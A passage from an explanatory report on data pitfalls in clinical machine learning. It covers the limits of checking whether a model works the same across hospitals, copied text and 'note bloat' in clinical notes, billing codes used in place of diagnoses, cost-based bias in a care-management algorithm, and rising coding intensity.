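A developer who can't identify the cue might train on data from several hospitals and keep only the relationships that hold at all of them. A typical check is to train on all but one hospital, test on that one, and repeat for each hospital. Pooling the data isn't enough, because in Zech's experiment pooling made the hospital a useful clue.

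This remedy would not catch a model's reliance on chest drains. Doctors at both Stanford and NIH treat collapsed lungs with drains, so the link between the two holds at both places and the filter would keep it. Jiménez-Sánchez's network did better on patients with drains, and that advantage grew from 0.08 to 0.15 when the network moved from Stanford to NIH.

The filter may also remove too much. Lasko and colleagues argue that hospital practice affects nearly everything in a record, so discarding every unstable pattern could be disastrous for a model's performance. A relationship might also differ between hospitals even though the biology is the same. In their November 2026 paper, Shahin and colleagues work out what such comparisons can and can't establish.

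Their main variables are as follows (some of the letters had other meanings in earlier formulas):

| Symbol | Meaning | In the records? |
|---|---|---|
| E | Hospital | Yes |
| Z* | The patient's true physiology | No |
| S | Whether staff performed the test (1 or 0) | Yes |
| V | Recorded test value | Only if S = 1 |
| Z | Learned representation, a model's summary of the record | Yes |
| Y | Outcome, such as death | Yes |

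Hospitals have different patients and also test them differently, and both differences affect the data. S is 1 if a clinician intended to order the test and nothing, such as the patient's death or discharge, prevented it. The representation Z is computed from the record, so it contains information about both the patient and the hospital.

### Why the value and the order can't be separated

The paper's first theorem is the basis for the claim that records can't show how much predictive information comes from a test's value and how much from the order. Let V° be the value the test would have given, whether or not anyone ordered it. The total information about the outcome is:

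I(Y; V°, S) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; V° | S)

We can estimate I(Y; S), the information that the test order alone gives about Y, from the records. We can't estimate I(Y; V° | S), the information that the test value would add, because V° is unknown for untested patients. If doctors order the test partly because they expect an abnormal result, we can't infer the untested patients' values from those of the tested patients.

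In the hospital that tested lactate in 200 of its 1,000 patients, 10 of the 100 patients with normal results died, as did 30 of the 100 with abnormal results and 16 of the 800 who weren't tested. Knowing only whether lactate was ordered provides about 0.05 bits of information about death (a fair coin toss provides one bit). How much the lactate value adds depends on what the untested patients' results would have been. The records are compatible with any figure from about 0.01 bits, if lactate was unrelated to death among those patients, to nearly 0.12 bits, if it was abnormal in almost exactly the 16 who died.

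Analyzing the recorded column instead doesn't help if it uses a sentinel value such as −1, because the column then reveals every order. Shahin and colleagues prove that the standard methods for dividing information into unique and shared parts would then assign no unique information to the order. In the example, these methods would count all 0.05 bits as shared by the value and the order, even if the measured values were useless.

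### What a comparison between hospitals tests

A comparison between hospitals asks whether patients with the same representation have the same risk everywhere:

p(y | z, e) = p(y | z)

Shahin and colleagues prove that this must hold if three assumptions are all true:

- Patients with the same true physiology have the same risk at every hospital, or p(y | z*, e) = p(y | z*). The paper calls this biological invariance, but a hospital that gives equally sick patients worse care would also violate it.
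- Once the true physiology and the hospital are known, neither the test order nor the representation provides further information about the outcome.
- Patients with the same representation have the same mix of true conditions at every hospital, or p(z* | z, e) = p(z* | z).

The risk for a given representation z is then Σ p(y | z*) p(z* | z), summed over the possible true conditions z*, and doesn't depend on the hospital. If the risk for the same z does differ between hospitals, at least one assumption must be false. The comparison doesn't show which one, so it can't establish that the biology differs.

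### A 9.6-point gap with the same biology

The paper's worked example has two hospitals and deliberately simple numbers. The true physiology is either sepsis or no sepsis, the representation is a high-risk flag, and the outcome is death within 30 days. At both hospitals, the flag catches 90% of patients with sepsis and wrongly marks 10% of the others. Mortality is also the same at both, at 80% with sepsis and 20% without. Only the share of patients with sepsis differs, at 30% in hospital A and 70% in hospital B. For 1,000 patients at each hospital, the calculation is:

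| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 300 | 700 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 270 | 630 |
| Flagged patients without sepsis | 70 | 30 |
| Deaths among flagged patients with sepsis | 216 | 504 |
| Deaths among flagged patients without sepsis | 14 | 6 |
| Deaths among all flagged patients | 230 of 340 (67.6%) | 510 of 660 (77.3%) |

Before rounding, the gap in mortality between the flagged patients is 9.6 percentage points. It arises because the flag is wrong more often at hospital A, where sepsis is rarer. Only 79.4% of flagged patients there have sepsis, compared with 95.5% at hospital B. In general:

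mortality of flagged patients = μ₀ + (μ₁ − μ₀) × π

Here μ₁ is mortality with sepsis, μ₀ is mortality without it, and π is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. For hospital A, this gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.794 = 0.676. The gap would disappear if sepsis didn't affect mortality, if both hospitals had the same share of sepsis patients, or if the flag never marked a patient without sepsis.

A developer who kept only relationships that hold at both hospitals would therefore reject this flag, even though its sensitivity, its specificity and the deadliness of the disease are the same at both.

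The records would look exactly the same in a very different situation. Suppose the flag is perfect, so that 340 patients at hospital A and 660 at hospital B have sepsis. Suppose also that the hospitals differ in how well their patients do:

| Mortality | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 67.6% | 77.3% |
| Without sepsis | 22.7% | 32.4% |

In both situations, 230 of 340 flagged patients die at hospital A and 510 of 660 die at hospital B, and the figures for unflagged patients are also the same in both situations. But moving a patient with sepsis from A to B doesn't change the risk of death in the first situation, while in the second it raises the risk by 9.6 percentage points. With about 340 flagged patients from each hospital, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in death rates, but no number of patients would show which explanation is right.

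Shahin and colleagues prove that this ambiguity arises whenever the biology is the same but the comparison fails, because another model with different biology fits the hospital, representation and outcome data equally well.

Finding no difference between hospitals doesn't prove the biology is the same. Suppose half of the flagged patients at each hospital have a genetic trait that the records don't mention. Carriers at hospital B have a risk ten points higher than carriers at hospital A, while non-carriers at B have a risk ten points lower than non-carriers at A. The average risks are equal, so the comparison finds no difference. Shahin and colleagues note that such exact cancellation would be unusual, so agreement between hospitals offers some support for the joint hypothesis. However, differences that nearly cancel could leave a gap between the averages that is too small to detect.

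### What could settle the question

Researchers could help settle this by having experts confirm the diagnoses in a sample of patients, which would give an estimate of the flag's error rate. If the flag makes both kinds of error equally often, and at the same rate in both hospitals, the mix of patients can explain a gap of at most 2.9 points with an error rate of 2%, 7.5 points with 5%, and 16.0 points with 10%. Explaining a 9.6-point gap without different biology or care would therefore require an error rate of at least about 6.3%.

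Testing every patient, as hospitals in practice do with some routine blood tests, removes the limit on separating test values from the decision to order the test. But it doesn't by itself remove the effect of hospitals having different patients. That also requires a test that captures everything about a patient's physiology that affects the outcome and works the same way at each hospital. In the worked example, if everyone got a perfect sepsis test, 30% of patients at hospital A and 70% at hospital B would test positive, and at both hospitals 80% of those patients would die.

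Few tests are perfect, but two imperfect ones can be enough if the condition is either present or absent. Suppose two hospitals each give both tests to every patient, which produces four possible combinations of results. The shares of patients with each combination must add up to 100%, so each hospital provides three independent figures. Together, the six figures are enough to find six unknowns: the share of sick patients at each hospital and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Researchers can then calculate the mortality of sick and healthy patients at each hospital.

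This works only if the hospitals have different shares of sick patients, each test is equally accurate at both hospitals and better than guessing, and the tests' errors are unrelated to each other and to the outcome. The records can't confirm all of these conditions, but laboratory knowledge about the tests can provide some support.

An eye-scan study described by Lasko and colleagues shows how useful it can be to measure the relevant anatomy directly. A model that decided which patients needed a specialist had an error rate of 5.5% on its original scanner but 46% on a new one. One part of the model turned the scan into a map of tissue layers, and another made the decision from that map. Retraining only the mapping part for the new scanner reduced the error rate to 3%. This was possible because the researchers knew which tissues mattered and could label them. An ordinary hospital record contains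 no comparable map of sepsis.

Deliberate changes in testing could also help. For example, hospitals could introduce a new testing rule at randomly chosen times, so that some variation in test orders is unrelated to how sick the patients are.

Shahin and colleagues' results assume that ordering a test affects the outcome only through the physiology in the model. A lactate result that leads to earlier treatment can violate this assumption, which changes the form of the problem. The analysis also treats the representation as fixed and ignores changes over time. The worked example uses only two states of health, and the paper contains no patient data. The theorems don't rule out estimating how large a biological difference could be, even when the data can't establish whether one exists.

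External validation is still just as useful for its usual purpose. Testing the original Epic sepsis model in Michigan showed how well it worked there, and a hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs that information whatever the reason for the result.

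## Copied and templated text in clinical notes

Much of the text in clinical notes is old. Clinicians often begin a note by reusing text from an earlier one, a habit called copy-forward. They also insert templates, which are blocks of ready-made text, and let the software import test results and medication lists. These practices cause note bloat, in which notes get longer without adding much new information.

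### How much of the text is new

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analyzed all the notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. The 104 million notes covered nearly 2 million patients and contained 33 billion words. A program counted any ten consecutive words in a note as duplicate text if the same sequence had already appeared in the patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the words were duplicates.

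The method misses paraphrases and some lightly edited copies. If a clinician copies a single 19-word sentence and changes the middle word, only nine unchanged words remain on each side, so no ten-word window matches. The method also counts a template phrase as a duplicate from its second appearance in a patient's record, even if nobody copied it from the earlier note.

The duplicated share of the text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some of this rise may come from the study's starting date, because a note from early 2015 had few earlier notes in the data to match. But Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, also found an increase when they compared each note with the same patient's previous one. Between 2009 and 2018, outpatient notes at one academic medical center became 60% longer, and the repeated share of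 their text rose by 11 percentage points.

In 2017, Wang, Khanna and Najafi traced the sources of the text in 23,630 hospital progress notes. In a typical note, the author had typed only 18% of the text, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates or other imports, as Mahajan, Poddar and colleagues report in *Identification of Semantically Similar Sentences in Clinical Notes* (2020).

The share of duplicate text depends on the kind of note. At Penn Medicine, nurses' care plans and physicians' progress notes were mostly duplicate text, while notes about phone calls or operations had less. Nearly half of the duplicate text (46%) matched a note by somebody else.

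### Why clinicians copy, and how errors persist

Steinkamp and colleagues see copying as a rational response to the way electronic records work. The software requires a new document for each encounter and a separate one from each author. A hospital patient therefore needs a new, comprehensive progress note every day, even if little has changed since the day before. Billing and legal requirements add to the pressure to copy.

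Copying also keeps important facts in view. The median patient record at Penn Medicine contained 4,285 words, so a doctor with ten typical patients would have about 43,000 words to read. Few doctors have time for that, so they copy the essentials into the latest note, which makes the record longer. A ban on copying could leave the facts scattered across many notes. Notes about phone calls contained only 42 new words on average, so a reader would have to read about a dozen of them to find 500 new words.

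Suppose a patient is admitted with pneumonia, and the note for day two mentions antibiotics. The treatment ends on day six, but the doctor writing the day eight note starts from the previous one and leaves the sentence in, so it now appears under day eight's date and signature. Checking when each entry reached the EHR can prevent some kinds of leakage, but it would not reveal that this sentence is out of date.

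An error can persist in the same way. If someone wrongly writes that the patient has diabetes, colleagues may copy the diagnosis into their own notes. A doctor who spots the mistake can leave it out of the next note, but Steinkamp and colleagues point out that the software offers no way to mark the existing copies as wrong. Anyone who reads the chart later may mistake five copies of one error for five independent confirmations, and a model trained on the chart may learn from the copies as if they were independent.

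### What repetition does to a model

Training minimizes a model's average loss, and every copy counts toward that average. If passage j appears cⱼ times, and we assume that all passages have the same length and that each copy of a passage has the same loss, then:

average loss = Σ cⱼ × loss(passage j) ÷ Σ cⱼ

A paragraph that appears in 20 notes has as much influence as 20 paragraphs that each appear once. Copying distorts the average only when it is uneven. If every passage appeared exactly twice, their relative weights would stay the same. In a hospital, patients with long stays and many similar notes get extra weight.

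Repetition also encourages memorization, which lets a model reproduce a passage word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes this as the best-supported finding in research on memorization, and notes that larger models need fewer repetitions. According to the research review in *Merlin* (2026), removing exact repeats from training text has reduced word-for-word memorization about tenfold, and near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact ones. Clinicians often edit what they paste, which creates near-copies in clinical notes.

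Similar effects appear in fine-tuning. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), the number of copies was a good predictor of which passages a model would memorize from heavily duplicated data, including a collection of emails. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that near-duplicates and reworded templates remain in large web collections even after deduplication, the removal of repeated text. These studies mostly concern ordinary text, so the size of the effect may differ for medical records. A memorized passage from a patient's chart is also a privacy risk.

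Copied text causes a different problem when a model reads a chart without training on it. Repeated passages use up part of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. What gets lost depends on where the software cuts. *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes* warns about a hospital model that reads only 512 tokens of a note, when the median note in the seizure study had 1,019. Many notes end with the treatment plan, so if the first half is copied history, a model that reads only the start may receive the old text and miss today's decision. If the software keeps the most recent notes instead, their repeated text can push out an older note with the only full account of an operation.

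### How copies distort word statistics

Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013), in *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, measured how copying affects two older methods of text analysis, using notes about patients with chronic kidney disease at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. On average, 29% of the text in a pair of notes about the same patient matched, compared with 2.9% for notes about different patients. Because all the patients had the same disease, Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to copying rather than to similar medical content.

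One of the methods looks for phrases, such as "heart attack", by finding words that occur together unusually often. It uses a score called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂ [P(both words together) ÷ (P(first word) × P(second word))]

In the kidney notes, five copies of one note were enough for the program to pick out the signature of a nurse practitioner ("NP") rather than a medical term. The nurse's surname and "NP" had a PMI of 10.2, which means the two words occurred together nearly 1,200 times as often as chance would predict.

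Cohen and colleagues compared the full set of notes with two smaller sets. The first contained only each patient's latest note. For the second, a program compared short stretches of text and left out notes too similar to those it had already kept.

| Notes analyzed | Number of notes | Phrases found | Phrases from three patients or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,557 | 15,814 | 36% |
| Latest note per patient | 1,247 | 2,527 | 1% |
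| Similar notes removed | 3,970 | 6,034 | 6% |

Cohen and colleagues found that 17 of the top 20 phrases from the full set came only from a single patient's chain of copied notes. This is evidence against the idea that the extra phrases are valuable because clinicians copy what matters most. Copying also hid useful phrases. With a related scoring method, the full set produced almost three times as many phrases as the latest notes alone but included only 54% of the phrases found in those notes.

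The second method was topic modeling, which groups words that tend to appear in the same documents, such as the names of several blood pressure drugs. A topic model trained on all 8,557 notes described new notes no better than one trained on the 1,247 latest notes. A third model, trained on the 3,970 less repetitive notes, did better than both, even though it had less than half as much data as the first.

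To isolate the effect of copying, the researchers repeated the analysis with 1,300 *Wall Street Journal* articles. Doubling or tripling every article left the list of phrases unchanged. Copying material at random, between one and five times, raised the number of phrases from about 2,500 to about 17,000 and made the topic model almost as poor as one trained on only 600 articles. These results support the point about uneven copying, although topic models did slightly worse even when every article was copied equally.

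These methods work directly from word counts, so they are especially sensitive to repetition. Neural networks trained to predict a particular outcome can learn to give repeated text less weight.

### Prediction models and ventilator settings

*"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks* (Liu, Capurro and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of neural networks on notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The networks predicted death in hospital, remaining length of stay, payment category and readmission within 30 days, the four tasks listed on the code page *Deduplicate EHR notes for downstream tasks*. The researchers removed repeated text in two ways, which usually did little harm to the predictions and in some cases improved them significantly.

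They also did the reverse and added duplicate notes to a patient's record, which made some correct predictions wrong. A duplicate contains no new facts, so the change must have come from the repetition itself or from other text that it displaced. These were deliberate attacks on the models, so they don't show how often everyday copying changes a prediction.

The strongest claim that copied text does harm comes from an August 2026 study of ventilators, the machines that help critically ill patients breathe. Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to choose a series of actions that earns the highest total reward. Every four hours, for up to three days, the model chose the volume of each breath, the pressure kept in the lungs between breaths and the concentration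 of oxygen. The reward for each choice was:

reward = change in blood oxygen − 0.375 × (large breaths) − 0.75 × (high oxygen concentration)

The last two terms are 1 if the model chose an aggressive setting and 0 if it didn't. The change in blood oxygen counts only if the patient's level is below 95% both before and after the choice.

The data, also from MIMIC-III, covered 10,125 intensive care stays with 157,924 notes. One version of the model received only measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen. A second also received a numerical summary of the latest notes as written. For a third, a program compared each sentence with the patient's earlier notes, and the model received separate summaries of the old and new sentences. A fourth separated old and new content in a similar way after converting the notes to numbers.

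Weng and colleagues used four statistical methods to estimate the total reward each version would earn. Separating old and new sentences raised the estimate by 0.27 to 0.75 over using the measurements alone, and by 0.28 to 0.69 over using the notes as written. The fourth version had smaller gains. Three of the four methods showed no clear improvement from adding the notes as written to the measurements.

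Despite the paper's title, the best version kept the repeated sentences and separated them from the new ones, so the result supports labeling old text more than deleting it. Some of the gain might come from extra detail, though. Each summary consisted of 64 numbers, so the versions with separate summaries had 128 numbers from the notes, while the version with unseparated notes had 64.

In one example from the paper, a nurse's note reported a planned operation and a possible transfusion, while the patient's breathing remained stable. The version using unseparated notes switched to larger breaths, while the other three, including the one without notes, kept the clinician's setting. Weng and colleagues attribute the switch to new information unrelated to breathing, so the example doesn't show that copied text misled the model. No patient received treatment based on any of the models, and Weng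 and colleagues caution that estimates from past records are not direct evidence of clinical benefit.

### Cutting a chart almost in half

If copied text does serious harm, removing it should improve a model's results. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* with TRACE, a program that shortens charts before a model reads them. TRACE removed 47.3% of the text, or about 220,000 tokens per patient, from the complete records of 1,000 randomly chosen patients from Stanford's hospitals.

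One of TRACE's two modules, the Reference Module, uses a log kept by Epic's software, which lists the templates and earlier notes that contributed to each note. The log doesn't identify which words came from which source, so the module compares the note with each one. It finds the longest stretch of text they share, then repeats the search on either side of it. It ignores matches shorter than 50 characters.

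Suppose yesterday's note reads "Patient with pneumonia, on day 2 of antibiotics, breathing comfortably on room air and eating normally." Today's is identical except that it says "day 3". The longest match is the 71 characters after the number. The text before the number also matches but is too short to count. If the log links the two notes, TRACE reduces today's sentence to "Patient with pneumonia, on day 3". This keeps the new fact, but a reader has to go back to yesterday's note to learn that "day 3" refers to antibiotics.

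The Frequency Module needs no log. It splits all notes into sentences and paragraphs and looks for exact repeats of at least 50 characters, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. If a passage appears in the records of more than five patients, the module treats it as a template and deletes every copy. If a passage appears more than once in one patient's record, the module keeps only the first copy. It would miss the pneumonia sentence because the number changed, but it can find repeats in notes written before the log existed or outside Epic's software.

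Two physicians reviewed samples of the text that TRACE had identified as templates and judged only 0.3% to 6.6% of it to be the author's own writing. In a separate check of 100 notes, TRACE found 86% of the template text. Neither check covered copied text, for which Cahoon and colleagues had no reliable reference. But 77% of the text TRACE flagged was copied and not templated.

The researchers then compared predictions from original and shortened notes. They used the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

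F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

A perfect score is 1.

| Prediction | Text removed | F1, original notes | F1, shortened notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding after childbirth | 31% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Readmission, Stanford | 30% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Readmission, Boston (MIMIC-III) | 12% | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Five-year survival, liver transplant | 24% | 0.36 | 0.35 |

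Before rounding, the differences ranged from −0.011 to +0.018. Cahoon and colleagues also asked Google's large language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to find facts stated in the notes. The average F1 score rose by 0.004 for 13 facts about liver transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for 7 facts about deliveries. Removing the same amount of text at random gave worse results, so the text TRACE selected was less useful than the rest.

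The repeated text therefore had little effect on the models' performance, for better or worse. This is good evidence that note bloat by itself does not ruin performance. The main benefit of removing it may be financial. Cahoon and colleagues project that a hospital system of Stanford's size would save $1.00 million to $13.58 million over three years, assuming that a model reads the patient's whole chart once per encounter.

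The groups used to test performance lost only 12% to 31% of their text, so the evidence doesn't extend to cuts of 47.3%. Deeper cuts might do harm, because repetition can be informative. For example, a problem that doctors mention every day may still be active.

Cahoon and colleagues also set a generous limit on lost performance, and they chose it after seeing the first results. They counted a result as acceptable if they could rule out a fall in F1 of 0.05 or more. For the survival prediction, a fall that size would be about a seventh of the original score.

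The prediction models for bleeding and readmission were trained and tested on patients from the same health system, which can hide a reliance on local templates. If one clinic uses a template for its sickest patients, the template's wording will predict their outcomes until the clinic rewrites it. Cahoon and colleagues expect that removing templates could help models work at other hospitals, but leave testing this to future research.

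### Errors that an average can hide

An average score can stay almost the same even if a model repeats a dangerous error. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have diabetes. A model finds 180 of them and wrongly reports diabetes in 20 other patients, for an F1 score of 360/400 = 0.900. Now suppose that a false diagnosis of diabetes is copied through the charts of five more patients, and the model reports all five as diabetic. The model is wrong about every patient whose chart contains the copied error, but its score falls by only 0.011, to 360/405 = 0.889. That is as large as the biggest fall in the TRACE predictions, and it would be easy to dismiss as noise.

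The score might not fall if the correct answers come from the same charts. In the TRACE study, clinicians read patients' records to establish the facts that Gemini had to find. A reviewer who believes a copied diagnosis will mark the model correct for repeating it.

TRACE also can't show what happens when an error disappears, because it keeps the first copy of a repeated passage. A false diagnosis that appeared in six notes still appears in one, so comparing the original and shortened charts measures the effect of repeating the error, not the effect of the error itself.

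Gains and losses can also cancel out. For readmissions at Stanford, the shortened notes helped the model identify more of the patients who returned, but it also raised more false alarms, and the F1 score stayed at 0.57. Some of this shift may come from the cutoff the researchers chose for each model, but the predictions for individual patients still changed.

A more direct test is to plant a known error in a chart and check whether it reaches the model's answer. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) did this with AI-written text. The added text changed average scores by about a percentage point or less, but some planted errors spread to other models' answers.

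## Billing codes used as if they were diagnoses

Many models learn from billing codes without the clinical notes behind them. Insurance claims are convenient for research because they cover millions of patients in a standard format. But payment rules influence which conditions hospitals and doctors record, so the presence or absence of a diabetes code doesn't prove whether a patient has diabetes.

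### What the payment rules reward

US doctors bill office visits by level, and higher levels pay more. In *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how coders set the level by rating the patient's problems, the data the doctor reviewed and the risk of complications. For example, a stable chronic illness counts as a low-complexity problem, while one that is getting worse counts as moderate. A visit reaches a given level if at least two of the three ratings do. Two doctors who give identical care can therefore bill different levels if one writes down less.

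The levels also leave room for interpretation. Nassar and colleagues, who work for the health software supplier Oracle Health, asked an in-house expert to recode 117 visits that a professional coder had already checked. The expert chose a different code for 65 of them (56%). Visits can be coded at too high or too low a level. The paper cites a federal estimate that 42% of Medicare claims for such visits in 2010 had the wrong code, and a Florida analysis that found doctors had billed nearly 9% of primary care visits at too low a level.

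For a hospital stay, the payment category matters most. Medicare's basic formula is:

payment = base rate × weight of the category

Suppose a hospital's base rate is $10,000. A coded complication that raises the payment weight from 1.0 to 1.4 adds $4,000 to the payment, whether or not it made the patient more expensive to treat. A second complication of the same grade usually adds nothing, so the hospital gains more from finding one that qualifies than from listing the rest.

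Insurers also have an incentive to collect diagnosis codes, because under risk adjustment, health plans with sicker members receive more money, and sickness is measured largely by those codes. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas' *Commercial risk adjustment*, a guide for doctors, asks them to code as specifically as possible and explains how diagnoses add to a patient's risk score. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans within Medicare, a diagnosis generally counts only if a clinician records it again each year, so a lifelong illness can disappear from the claims in a year when nobody bills for it. The American Hospital Association's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) cites an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that exaggerated coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

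Codes matter less for payment in Canada, where hospitals have traditionally received most of their money as a yearly lump sum and an extra code for one patient usually brings in nothing. Coders therefore have less reason to exaggerate, but also less reason to be thorough. *Assessing Validity of ICD-9-CM and ICD-10 Administrative Data* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2008) compared the codes for 4,008 Canadian hospital stays with the patients' charts. Depending on the condition, the ICD-10 codes identified between about 13% and 81% of the patients who had it.

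### How the incentive reaches a model

A model can use codes as inputs, learn to predict them as outcomes, or both. When a code is an input, the model weights it according to how it was associated with the outcome in the training data. Suppose a hospital starts coding mild kidney disease that it used to leave uncoded. Patients with the code are now healthier on average, but a model trained on older records still adds as much risk for the code as before.

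As an outcome, the code takes the place of the disease. For a patient with characteristics x, the model learns:

P(code | x) = s × P(ill | x) + f × [1 − P(ill | x)]

Here, s is the share of ill patients who get the code, and f is the share of other patients who get it. For a patient whose true risk is 40%, the model predicts a risk of about 21% if s is 50% and f is 2%. If new software raises s to 90% and f to 5%, a retrained model predicts 39% for the same patient.

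If s and f are the same for everyone, the percentages are wrong but the ranking of patients is still right. The ranking can be wrong too when coding habits differ. Suppose one clinic codes 90% of its ill patients and another codes 50%, with f at 2% in both. A patient at the first clinic with a true risk of 30% gets a score of 28%, while a patient at the second with a true risk of 40% gets only 21%. A held-out test won't reveal this mistake, because the test patients' outcomes are codes from the same two clinics.

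### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

The money attached to billing codes can also be the outcome a model predicts, rather than an input like the first-day hospital charges that predicted deaths so well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose which patients with complex illnesses would get extra support. The algorithm used insurance claims, including diagnosis codes, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

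The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar control. These clinical measures matter because the count of chronic conditions itself relies on diagnosis codes.

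The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. A low score could therefore predict a patient's spending accurately but understate how much care they needed.

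To measure the effect on the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until no more such swaps were possible. The share of patients above the cutoff who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only the outcome being predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the model's top 3% when it predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the original problem in a national dataset of 3.7 million patients. An experimental score that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%.

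This is unusually clear evidence that the choice of outcome caused the harm, because the inputs and the training method could stay the same. The replacement still has some of the problem, because a person who rarely sees a doctor has few recorded conditions as well as low costs. Counting conditions makes the model depend less on how much care people receive, but checking how much dependence remains would require laboratory values.

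### When sepsis codes rose faster than sepsis

Coding habits also change over time. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, counted sepsis cases once from billing codes and once from EHR data showing blood cultures, a course of antibiotics and signs of failing organs.

| Change per year, 2009–2014 | Billing codes | Clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with sepsis | +10.3% | +0.6% |
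| Deaths in hospital among sepsis patients | −7.0% | −3.3% |

At these rates, coded sepsis would rise by 63% in five years and clinically defined sepsis by 3%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The extra codes probably went to milder cases, which would help explain why deaths fell faster among coded patients. A model trained on the codes would learn that sepsis was becoming much more common and much less deadly.

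The clinical count depends on staff behavior, since someone has to order a culture and antibiotics. But when the researchers checked both methods against medical charts, the clinical one found 70% of sepsis cases and the codes found only 32%. About three-quarters of the coded cases were real. So the rise in codes doesn't mean that hospitals were coding too much sepsis overall, since the codes still missed most cases.

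A change in the coding system itself can do more sudden harm. In October 2015, US hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the ICD, which has several times as many diagnosis codes. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of a comparable change on models trained on MIMIC-III. In 2008, the Boston hospital that supplied the data for MIMIC-III replaced its intensive care software, and the new system used different item codes for the same measurements. For a model trained on earlier years, the AUROC fell by 0.29 for predicting death and by 0.10 for predicting a long stay.

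Grouping the item codes into clinical concepts, so that old and new codes for heart rate counted as the same thing, limited the falls to 0.06 and 0.03. Grouping codes this way can therefore prevent most of the loss when a code's name changes but its meaning stays the same. It can't help when coders apply the same code to a different group of patients, as they seem to have done with sepsis. The item codes identified measurements and weren't used for billing, so these figures don't show how much a new billing rule would harm a model.

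### AI tools and coding intensity

Coding intensity, the number and severity of the codes staff record for patients in a given state of health, was rising before generative AI reached hospitals. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence of the trend in hospital bills from 2012 to 2019. AI software could now accelerate it through ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, and coding tools, which search notes and test results for more diagnoses to bill.

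For the report, Wennberg and colleagues analyzed hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025, using data from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of US health insurers. They called an admission complex if its payment category included a complication or another significant illness. For births, they also compared a code for anemia after heavy bleeding with records of blood transfusions, a common treatment for that anemia.

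| Share of admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Births with anemia code, hospitals where it grew by over 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Births with anemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Births with transfusion, hospitals where anemia code grew by over 30% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
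| Births with transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The contrast between hospitals is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers grouped the hospitals by how fast their codes had grown, which guaranteed a gap in growth. The fast-growing hospitals also started below the others, which suggests that some were catching up after years of incomplete coding. But catching up doesn't explain why they ended well above the others.

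The transfusion figures are ambiguous too. Wennberg and colleagues describe transfusion rates as relatively flat, but the rates rose by half at the hospitals where anemia codes grew fastest. Doctors often treat milder anemia with iron, so software that found overlooked mild cases would also make codes increase much faster than transfusions.

A chart audit provides the strongest evidence of false codes. At one hospital system, the share of maternity admissions with the anemia code rose from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. An insurer had its own obstetrician review cases there and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical of 2024, under 4.7% of maternity admissions had the condition, much closer to the 2022 rate than to the 2024 rate. However, the insurer chose a system where use of the code had grown exceptionally, and its report doesn't give the number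 of charts reviewed.

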